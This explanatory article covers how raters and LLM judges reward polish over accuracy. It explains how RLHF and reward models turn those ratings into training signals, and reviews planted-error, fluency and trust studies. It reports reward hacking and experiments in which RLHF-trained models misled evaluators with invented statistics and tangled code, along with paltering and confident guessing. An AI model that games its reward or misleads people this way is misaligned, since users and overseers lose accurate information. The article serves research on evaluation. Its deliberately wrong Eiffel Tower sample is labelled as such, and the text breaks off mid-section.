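# Polished answers that hide factual errors, and the problem of defining a good response

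## How chatbot answers are rated and how ratings train models

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. This ability alone makes a poor assistant, so developers collect judgements on the chatbot's answers from people or other language models, mostly of the form "this answer is better than that one", and train it to give answers that would win such comparisons. Many public rankings of chatbots use the same kind of judgement. However, judges often favour an answer for being long, well formatted, fluent, confident or friendly, even if it is wrong or shallow, and training on their choices teaches the chatbot to write answers with those features.

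Take a small question: when did the Eiffel Tower stop being the tallest structure in the world? A plain answer would be "In 1930, when New York's Chrysler Building overtook it." Here is a more polished one:

> **The Eiffel Tower's record**
>
> The Eiffel Tower was the tallest structure in the world for 42 years, until **1931**.
>
> - **1889:** The tower opens for the World's Fair in Paris, at about 300 metres.
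> - **1931:** The Empire State Building opens in New York, at 381 metres, and takes the title.

The polished answer names the wrong skyscraper and is off by one year. Its other details are correct, since the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and the Empire State Building opened in 1931 at the stated height. A judge with thirty seconds and no special knowledge of the New York skyline would see dates, heights and a tidy timeline in one answer and a single sentence in the other, and would probably pick the timeline. The judge would need to do a search to choose correctly, and nothing in the polished answer prompts one.

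### Presentation and substance

The two answers differ in *presentation*, which covers length, formatting, fluency, tone and expressed confidence. They also differ in *substance*, which covers what an answer says and whether that is true, relevant and deep enough for the question. A *surface cue* is a feature of presentation that a judge treats as a sign of quality.

Presentation is often a real part of quality. Someone changing a tap washer needs to turn off the water before unscrewing the tap, and numbered steps make that order easier to see than a dense paragraph with the same facts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by a researcher who worked on the open Tülu 3 models, Lambert (2025) gives an example in which two models name the right president but only one gives a usable answer. Both received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama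 3.1 405B Base, a raw language model, continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had been further trained as an assistant, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

Presentation misleads when it implies something false about the substance. Readers normally take a confident tone to mean that the writer has grounds for the claim, so a guess written in that tone gives them false information. A judge can't tell from the tone whether the confidence is justified. That requires knowing whether the claim is true, which was already the hard part of judging the answer.

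Style and content are also hard to separate in practice. Lambert compares two answers to a question about sleeping better. One is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The other has headings, numbered "quick wins" and a closing rule of thumb, but it also adds advice, such as getting morning light and leaving bed when sleep won't come. If a judge prefers the long answer, the vote doesn't show whether the reason was the headings or the extra advice.

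### From comparisons to a score

Such votes became important through a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert describes a three-step recipe that became standard with OpenAI's InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first train a language model on well-written examples of questions and answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing it. Then they gather comparisons and fit a scoring model to them. Finally, they train the chatbot to get higher scores from that model.

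The comparisons take the form of *preference pairs*. The chatbot produces two answers to one prompt, and a *rater*, the person who scores or compares answers, picks the better one. What goes into the dataset is the prompt, the winner and the loser, across a great many prompts and raters. Developers then fit a *reward model*, usually a copy of the language model adapted to put out a single number for any answer. The fit relies on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score rA and answer B the score rB, then

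P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's recorded choice. It is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and about 1.31 if the rater chose B. In the second case, the training procedure adjusts the model more strongly, raising B's score and lowering A's.

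Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Adding ten to both scores leaves the prediction at 73%, so a high score does not mean that an answer is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". Even when both answers in a pair are wrong, raters still pick a winner, and the reward model learns from whatever set that answer apart. Giving each answer a single score also makes a strong assumption about people. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that such scores can express only transitive preferences. If raters as a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores will fit.

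Rankings of chatbots commonly use the same curve on another scale, the Elo scale from chess, where ratings run to four digits:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(RA − RB)/400))

A model rated 100 Elo points above another should win about 64% of comparisons between them. One unit of reward-model score corresponds to roughly 174 Elo points.

With the reward model in hand, reinforcement learning can start. The chatbot generates several answers to each of a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot's parameters so that the wording of high-scoring answers becomes more probable. Then the cycle repeats. The quantity to maximise, which *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) writes out in its standard form, is the average reward minus a penalty:

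average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) grows as the chatbot's probabilities drift away from those of a saved earlier version, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Developers need this penalty because they fitted the reward model to a limited sample of answers, and its scores become less reliable as the chatbot's answers become less like those the raters saw. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The raters' choices are still the only evidence about what a good answer is.

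Human raters are slow and expensive, so a language model often replaces them. Such an *LLM judge* can label preference pairs for training and rank finished models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models, uses LLM judges in AA-Briefcase, a test made up of long office projects. For each project, the judge compares two models' submissions twice, once on which has the "deeper, better-structured analysis" and once on which looks more professional, and the firm keeps a separate Elo rating for each. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was rated 293 points higher than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, on presentation and 120 points higher on analysis. Under the standard Elo formula, Carbon would win about 84% of presentation comparisons against Argon and 67% of analysis comparisons, though these figures are rough because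 the firm uses a variant that allows for unreliable judges. Separate ratings are surely better than one blended vote, but the definition of good analysis includes "better-structured", so the analysis rating still partly reflects presentation, which it was supposed to exclude.

### Why ratings lean towards what is cheap to see

A judge notices headings and a confident tone at once, but checking a fact takes time and often expertise. A rating therefore reflects the judge's impression of quality, with more weight on the parts that are easy to inspect. Training uses the rating as a *proxy*, a measurable score that the procedure optimises in place of actual quality.

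An example with invented numbers shows how easily ratings can favor a wrong answer. Suppose 100 raters compare the two Eiffel Tower answers. Thirty look up the date and choose the plain answer, which is correct. The other 70 judge by appearance, and 80% of them choose the polished one. The polished answer wins by 56 votes to 44, so a reward model that matches these votes must score it about 0.24 higher than the correct answer. For the plain answer to win, at least 38 of the 100 raters would have to check the date. Experiments with planted errors suggest that real raters miss many of them.

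The bias toward surface cues gets worse when the reward model generalises. Every preference pair has a longer answer and a shorter one, and many have one with more formatting, so a rule such as "longer is usually better" improves the model's predictions across the dataset. The date on which the Chrysler Building overtook the Eiffel Tower may matter in only one pair out of a hundred thousand, so learning it improves only that prediction. Even if raters check facts fairly often, the model can therefore learn surface cues from their choices more easily than facts.

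Lambert similarly explains that RLHF tends to make chatbots wordy because users who judge quickly often find longer answers more thorough or trustworthy, and training matches the average preference of many raters. For example, Lambert asked two versions of Tülu 3 70B what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. The version trained only on example answers replied in four paragraphs. The version also trained on preference pairs, using a form of DPO meant to control length, gave a longer reply with five numbered points, a list of four applications and a list of four challenges. Lambert judged that the two replies contained similar information.

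Extra bullet points are a mild example of *reward hacking*, in which the proxy score rises while real quality stays flat or falls. It requires no intention, because training strengthens whatever scored well. Lambert quotes a note from the developers of Alibaba's early Qwen models, who found that DPO improved the models' results with human judges but lowered their benchmark scores. The team behind the later Olmo 3 models faced a similar choice between saved versions of their model. They released one that did better at mathematics, coding and reasoning instead of those that LLM judges rated highest in conversation. They could do this because a program can check answers in those subjects. Developers now also use such checks directly as a reward, so no rater is needed for that material, but most of what people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way.

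An LLM judge is cheaper than human raters but doesn't necessarily check facts. AA-Briefcase also grades submissions against a rubric, a list of criteria for each task. According to its instructions, the judge will never receive the sources a submission cites and should assess whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed". An invented citation that meets this standard could presumably pass. There is a practical reason for this approach, since opening every source for every criterion would cost far more. In a test of legal work, Artificial Analysis does pay to check every document against the source files, and a submission with a material fabrication gets no credit.

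### How often current models guess

Chatbots have improved a great deal, but they still make factual errors. When Artificial Analysis introduced *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from authoritative academic and industry sources. It was meant to measure both a model's factual knowledge and its ability to recognise gaps in it. The current version has 3,000 questions. A language model grades each reply against a reference answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

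Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect replies divided by all replies that were not correct, which also include partial answers and admissions that the model doesn't know. The October figures below come from the Gemini 4 Carbon announcement, and the November ones from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model and effort setting | Reported | Hallucination rate |
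|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | October 2026 | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, not among all questions. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. Calculating wrong answers per hundred questions also requires a model's accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly and gave a wrong answer to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5 wrong answers per hundred questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, Artificial Analysis reports a net score (correct answers minus incorrect ones) of 48. Together with its 50% rate, that implies about 65 right and 17 wrong. Gemini 4 Argon answered fewer questions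 correctly, about 48, but gave only about 2 wrong answers. Even Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, with 79% correct and a net score of 67, gave about 12 wrong answers per hundred.

These numbers overstate the errors a user would meet in everyday conversation, because the firm removed questions that had become easy for models, and because the test covers knowledge stored in the model, whereas many chatbots can search the web. The test also doesn't measure tone, so it can't show how confident the wrong answers sounded. The spread between 4% and 59% does show that models don't have to guess when they lack knowledge, since Argon knew less than Opus and guessed far less.

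How often a model guesses depends partly on what its score rewards. If only correct answers count, a guess can raise the score but never lower it, so a model should always guess. The net score on AA-Omniscience adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining. A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores 2p − 1 on average, which is better than declining only when p is above one half. The firm that runs the benchmark can apply this rule because it has the reference answers. A rater comparing two replies usually doesn't have them, and may well find a fluent guess more helpful than "I don't know".

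## Human raters and answers with planted errors

Researchers plant errors in chatbot answers to measure how often raters miss mistakes. Votes on ordinary answers don't show this, because usually nobody has worked out which statements are false. The researchers put a wrong name, number or piece of advice into an answer and count how often people prefer it to a correct one. If they also vary length, grammar or tone, they can measure how far each makes up for a false statement in raters' judgments.

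### Long answers with errors against short correct ones

Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, ran such an experiment in 2023 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They took 40 general-interest questions from an existing test set, leaving out coding, mathematics and creative writing so that any adult could judge the answers. GPT-4 wrote six kinds of answer to each question. One kind was correct, and three contained factual errors: one minor, several minor or several major. The other two had correct facts but read as if someone learning English had written them, with spelling mistakes in one and grammar mistakes in the other. Each kind had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50, for a total of twelve answers per question. GPT-4 sometimes left out the errors that the prompt called for, so Wu and Aji read every answer and edited it where necessary.

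The errors were not subtle. An answer with minor errors to a question about how to deal with stress recommended ten hours of sleep and meditation with a professional called John Zen. An answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Matching each of the twelve kinds of answer against every other, in both orders and on all 40 questions, gives 5,280 comparisons. 377 crowd workers judged them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker had completed more than 5,000 tasks, and the web page kept them from submitting a verdict in the first 20 seconds. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree, attended two training sessions and judged a sample of 200 comparisons, spending about two minutes on each. GPT-4 was also used as a judge. Because it was judging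 its own writing, Wu and Aji added Anthropic's Claude-1 as a second LLM judge. They converted each group's verdicts into Elo ratings, counting a tie as half a win.

| Answer | Words | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct | 50 | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 100 | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 100 | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
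| Several major factual errors | 100 | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct facts, spelling mistakes | 100 | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Correct facts, grammar mistakes | 100 | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Under the Elo formula, these ratings imply the following shares of wins for a 100-word answer over a correct 50-word one:

| The 100-word answer has | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
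| no errors | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |
| one minor error | 65% | 65% | 86% | 77% |
| several minor errors | 59% | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| several major errors | 58% | 31% | 21% | 40% |

As the long answer's contents go from correct to absurd, its share falls by only nine points with the crowd but by 37 with the experts. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its Elo rating by 121 points with the crowd, while several major errors lowered a long answer's rating by only 66. With the experts, the cut lowered the rating by 133 points and the errors by 270.

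The crowd probably didn't like the false advice. Many of these votes must have come from people who skimmed, because anyone who took in a recommendation of ten coffees a day for stress would object to it without needing a search. Skimmers' votes are partly noise, which tends to cancel out when a reward model learns from thousands of votes. But the skimmers in this experiment also responded to length more than truth, and that bias doesn't cancel out.

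GPT-4 failed in another way. It clearly detected major errors, since it rated answers containing them far below correct ones of the same length, but it gave detail more weight than minor errors. In one comparison, on resolving conflicts at work, the longer answer recommended an invented "Ollivander Method" that involved finding "a magical solution". GPT-4 wrote in its verdict that the name came from Harry Potter and might be a typographical error, but it still chose that answer because the other one, which was correct but short and misspelt, had less detail. The judging prompt is partly responsible, since it listed "level of detail" among the things to rate. Both LLM judges are also several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how a judge built on a 2026 model would perform, though the human scores should be less outdated.

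### Where the experts disagree with the headline

According to the abstract of *Style Over Substance*, judges rate answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that are too short or contain grammatical errors. This is true of GPT-4 and Claude-1, which rated long ungrammatical answers 90 and 75 points below long answers with several major factual errors. For the crowd the same difference is 10 points, close to a tie. The claim does not hold for the experts, who rated long ungrammatical answers with correct facts at 1108, well above long answers with several minor errors (1024) or several major ones (892). At those ratings, an expert would prefer the ungrammatical answer to one with several major errors about 78% of the time. Among the long answers with factual errors, only those with a single minor error rated higher than the ungrammatical ones, by 29 points.

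Expert ratings also give little support to the claim about short answers. Experts rated a short correct answer about the same as a long one with several minor errors, and far higher than one with major errors.

With 200 comparisons across twelve kinds of answer, each kind appeared in about 33 comparisons and each pairing in about three. The sampling error on each expert rating is therefore very roughly 55 points, so the experts' 84-point preference for bad grammar over several minor errors is weak evidence, while their 216-point preference for bad grammar over major errors is fairly reliable. If anything, the true preferences may be stronger, because each kind of answer started at 1000 and could move by at most 32 points per comparison, and 33 comparisons may have been too few for the ratings to reach their true values.

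Experts and crowd workers also hardly agreed with each other. Wu and Aji measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.08 between crowd workers and experts and 0.51 between GPT-4 and Claude-1.

### Errors in answers of the same style

A more recent test removed the difference in style. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers had one model answer the same prompt twice, producing two long answers similar in style and quality. They then changed one to three names, numbers or dates in one answer and corrected any obvious mistakes they noticed in the other. Three annotators judged every pair. On average, they called 18% of the pairs ties and chose the more accurate answer in 76.83% of the rest.

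Out of 100 judgements, that is about 63 right, 19 wrong and 18 ties. If the annotators who missed the error but still chose an answer were guessing, about 19 of the 63 right choices were lucky, and only 44 came from noticing the error. In the invented vote on the Eiffel Tower, the correct answer needed 38 checkers out of 100 to win, so with 44 it would have won by about 55 to 45. These annotators did much better than the 2023 crowd, but the people, questions and errors were all different, so it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from matching the style.

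Paying raters by results may not make them more careful. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment on a related job, in which annotators corrected labels that an AI system had filled in. They showed a weak tendency to leave errors unreported, which saved them work, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference to their accuracy.

### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to vary the tone of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by five chatbots. The instructions included responding "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" and sounding cautious and unfamiliar with the topic. Crowd workers marked the kinds of error in each of 1,500 answers, and other workers scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5. To estimate the true error rates, Hosking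 and colleagues labelled 300 of the answers themselves.

Crowd workers generally missed factual errors, missing more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in answers written without instructions about tone, whereas the researchers' own labels showed fewer. Cautious answers probably had a lower error rate because they were shorter and made fewer claims that could be false. A chatbot that had become more careful would therefore have looked less accurate to these raters.

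The hidden instructions changed the content of the answers as well as the tone. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model in its cautious mode said it didn't know much about that and explained ordinary gin instead. Outright refusals rose from 3.5% of answers to 24%, and Hosking and colleagues left these out of the main comparison. They used their own labels to correct for the remaining changes in content, but the people who made those labels knew the hypothesis and could presumably notice the tone as well as anyone.

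An earlier experiment in the same work examined how much errors matter to raters once someone has noticed them. Crowd workers checked 900 answers for ten kinds of error, a separate group gave overall scores, and a regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of information from the request had much smaller weights. Some of this difference may come from the method. If scorers overlooked a factual error that the checkers had found, the regression would include it as an error with no penalty. This makes no difference to anyone training on the scores, however, because errors that scorers overlook also go unpenalized in training.

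Answers that seemed more assertive also tended to get higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may simply sound more assertive, so this figure alone doesn't prove that the raters were biased. However, Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same quality score. They call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in many other ways.

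### Asking about accuracy separately

If raters let detail or confidence make up for errors, they could judge accuracy separately. Wu and Aji proposed this in their Multi-Elo Rating System. For every pair of answers, the judge gives separate verdicts on accuracy (whether the facts and logic are sound), helpfulness (whether the answer is relevant and deep enough) and language (clarity, grammar and tone). Each criterion has its own Elo rating.

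GPT-4's preferences differed greatly between the single overall rating and the accuracy rating. A long answer with several minor errors beat a short correct one 65% of the time on the overall rating, but only 28% of the time on accuracy. An answer with several major errors won 21% of the time overall and 11% on accuracy. Length had little effect on the accuracy rating, where a long correct answer beat a short correct one 56% of the time, compared with 90% on the overall rating.

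Crowd workers did not improve when judging accuracy alone. They still preferred the long answer with major errors to the short correct one, by 60% to 40%, and gave short correct answers an accuracy rating of 963, against 955 for short answers with several major errors. Experts given the same choice preferred the long answer 39% of the time, up from 31%, which is worse but well within the noise of a 200-comparison sample.

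Asking about accuracy separately helps a judge who has noticed an error but weighed it against other considerations. GPT-4's comments on the Ollivander Method show that it did this, so its verdict changed when it was asked about accuracy alone. A crowd worker who never noticed the flute yoga will still rate accuracy from a general impression.

Each question also needs its own prompt. When Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 for all three ratings in one prompt, it again rated a long answer with one minor error above a short correct one for accuracy, at 1221 to 1146. With separate prompts, it rated the short correct answer higher, at 1158 to 1120. Even then, the three ratings were not independent. GPT-4 rated the language of long correct answers at 1415 and that of long answers with several major factual errors at 995, although nothing was wrong with their English. It also marked ungrammatical answers down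 by 182 points on accuracy, although all their facts were correct.

People also have trouble judging factual accuracy separately from other qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed crowd workers some answers that belonged to a different prompt. The mismatch made the answers less relevant but didn't change whether their facts were true, and the instructions said to judge facts in absolute terms. The workers still reported more factual errors in these answers. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an opinion of the whole answer first and then find errors to match. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, found a similar pattern among evaluators who assessed answers from several anonymised chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance and consistency, and they relied more on surface cues as the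 tasks became denser. The scoring forms also changed between rounds, so density may not be the whole cause.

Experts are the obvious alternative to crowd workers. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares an LLM judge's scores for 1,600 machine-written summaries with existing human ratings of them. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the average of three experts and 0.04 with the average of five crowd workers. The crowd workers seemed careful by the usual checks. They were screened native English speakers paid an average of $12 an hour, and their averaged ratings were reliable, with a coefficient of 0.83. But these ratings varied with the article being summarised and showed no significant relation to the system that wrote the summary. A developer who checked only for consistency would have trusted the ratings, although they were useless for telling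 good summarisers from bad ones. The study draws no conclusion about which group was more able, because the experts had a second round in which they could see one another's ratings and the crowd workers did not.

Even with separate ratings, a developer who wants to rank models or train one usually needs a single number, and so has to decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to helpfulness. GPT-4 rated the long answer with several minor errors as more helpful than the short correct one about 80% of the time. If helpfulness gets enough weight in the total, the answer with errors will again score higher.

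### Models that learned the style of a better model

Training small open models on ChatGPT's published answers became popular in 2023, and several teams announced that their models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built such models from base models of up to 13 billion parameters for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better.

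Tests with known answers gave different results. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20 before training on general ChatGPT conversations and 15 afterwards. ChatGPT scored 31. The model had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT used a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation model 81%, and a second ChatGPT answer 83%. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. One imitation model explained a reinforcement learning technique in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a bulleted list of differences and a closing summary, but every item on the list was wrong.

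GPT-4 as a judge followed the same trends as the crowd workers, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. But the crowd workers judged answers to everyday prompts, while the factual test used trivia questions, so some of the answers they liked may have been perfectly good. Gudibande and colleagues didn't count how many of those answers were false. They did show that a developer who looked only at the human ratings would have thought the model was close to ChatGPT and missed a fall in its factual knowledge.

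### Training for approval

An imitation model copies a style that people already like, whereas RLHF rewards whatever raters approve of, including behavior that no existing model shows. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

Their reading task used passages of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, each with a question and two possible answers. The model picked one answer and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the coding task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

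For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model against a reward model built from the votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers, and another against a reward model built from people's verdicts on arguments about similar passages. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for coding. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. They then compared evaluators' verdicts on 250 questions per task, before and after training the models.

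| Task and source of reward | Approval by evaluators | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Coding, two easiest tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the rise. On the reading task, random guessing would give the wrong verdict half the time, so evaluators with the passage on their screens did about as well as chance or worse. They didn't put less effort into checking the trained model's answers. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained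 model's code (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it.

The evaluators' comments suggest why they accepted the trained models' wrong answers. Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer might defend option A and then recommend option B. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong option with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. The trained model's programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, although it often failed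 the evaluator's first test.

### What the critique leaves standing

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. During training, the program cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. When asked, GPT-4o judged the remaining text insufficient to settle the question for 86 to 88% of the examples. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the story. The model in training could therefore rarely find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

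They then fixed the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. To see how much the missing text mattered, they cut the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but the decline in the original run must also have depended on the older model or its prompt.

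According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team regards the limits as part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. That reasoning fits a person with three minutes to judge a long passage, but it doesn't fit training a model to answer questions about a text, since no developer would deliberately hide the text from the model. The reading experiment shows that a model that mostly couldn't know what was right, but was optimised to sound right, will persuade educated people who have the source in front of them, though it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

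The repair by Chandna and colleagues covered only one of the three settings and included no study with human evaluators. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. The coding result has held up better so far. The same kind of cut affected only about a third of the problem descriptions, and the evaluators could run the programs. But a 384-token limit on the model's output may have pushed it towards the dense code that the evaluators found hard to read. Nine of the ten evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, but with so few people the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

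In a different setting, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found that RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect rating of 5 by 48%, to more than 80%. In a test called Marketplace, the same training also made the model use more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Planted-error experiments don't cover paltering. A rater could check every sentence of a paltering answer, find nothing false and still be misled.

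## Readers' trust in fluent, conversational and warm chatbots

Raters usually compare two answers, so they can notice where the two disagree. Someone using a chatbot normally reads only one, and nobody has asked them to look for mistakes. Researchers in communication and psychology have therefore tested how a single chatbot's style affects whether people believe it.

### Eloquent errors

Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands ran an experiment in 2026 using chats about *The Lord of the Rings*. They tested four versions of a chatbot, which wrote either fluently or curtly and gave answers with or without false statements. All the participants had first passed a quiz on the subject. According to *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, Radboud's overview of its research, users rated the fluent chatbot with incorrect information as highly as the curt one with correct answers.

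Readers gave the eloquent, wrong chatbot and the curt, correct one equal ratings, so fluency must have raised a chatbot's rating about as much as errors lowered it. This doesn't show that readers ignored the errors, because the ratings would then be equal only if fluency had added nothing either. Each effect could be a full point on the rating scale or a small fraction of one.

Ignorance is a less likely explanation because the quiz showed that these people knew the books. But someone who can name every member of the Fellowship may still not know the particular detail that the chatbot got wrong. Readers also had little reason to be careful, since a false belief about a novel does them no harm.

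### Processing fluency

Psychologists explain results like this with *processing fluency*, the ease with which a person takes in information. People tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones at about chance. A common account is that easy reading feels like familiarity, and familiar claims are more often true than false, so relying on ease usually works.

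In the best-supported version of this effect, a claim is easier to process and seems truer the second time someone reads it. Alice Dechêne and colleagues combined 51 studies in 2010 and found a moderate effect of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made false claims more believable even to people who knew the correct answer.

The evidence on how a text's appearance affects readers has held up less well. A 2007 study of 40 students found that a hard-to-read font helped them solve trick questions, supposedly because the difficulty made them more careful. In 2015, Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues pooled 17 studies with more than 7,000 participants and found no such benefit. So making chatbot answers harder to read would probably annoy readers without making them more careful.

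Processing fluency can't fully explain why readers trust chatbots. A well-written paragraph is easier to read than a clumsy one, but it also suggests that the writer is educated and knows the subject. That inference is fairly reliable when the writer is a person, but language models write well about almost everything, including subjects on which they are wrong.

### The Dr. Fox lectures

Older research looked at speakers. In a study published in 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor, introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox and had him lecture on mathematical game theory and the education of physicians. They coached him to fill the talk with invented words, non sequiturs and contradictions, and to deliver it with humour and warmth. The 55 listeners, some of whom watched a recording, included psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers. They gave him mostly favourable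 ratings.

The study had no second lecture for comparison, so it couldn't show how much of the approval was due to the actor's manner. His impressive introduction alone might have been enough to win it. Later experiments varied the speaker's expressiveness and the amount of content separately, and also tested what students had learned. Philip Abrami, Les Leventhal and Raymond Perry reviewed these experiments in 1982 and found that expressiveness had a large effect on ratings and a small one on test scores, while content had a clear effect on test scores and little effect on ratings.

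That later result is better evidence than the famous lecture and closer to the problem with chatbot ratings. The claim that Dr. Fox fooled his audience is weaker. In 2014, Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed students the original recording and asked whether they had learned anything, a question missing from the original questionnaire. The students again rated the lecture favourably, but most said they had not.

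Students seem to take an expressive manner as a sign of knowledge. *Instructors’ expressive nonverbal behavior hinders learning when learners’ prior knowledge is low* describes a large literature in which students regard teachers who smile and gesture as better organised and more knowledgeable. As its title states, such behaviour can impair learning in students who know little about the subject, who are also the least able to judge the content. A chatbot has no face or hands, so it can be expressive only through its wording.

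### Conversational wording and false health advice

In *Chat but Verify* (*Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*), Liao and Sundar tested how conversational wording affects credibility. They told 477 people that they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a prepared list, received a reply containing false information, and rated its credibility. The replies were worded more conversationally for some participants than for others. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

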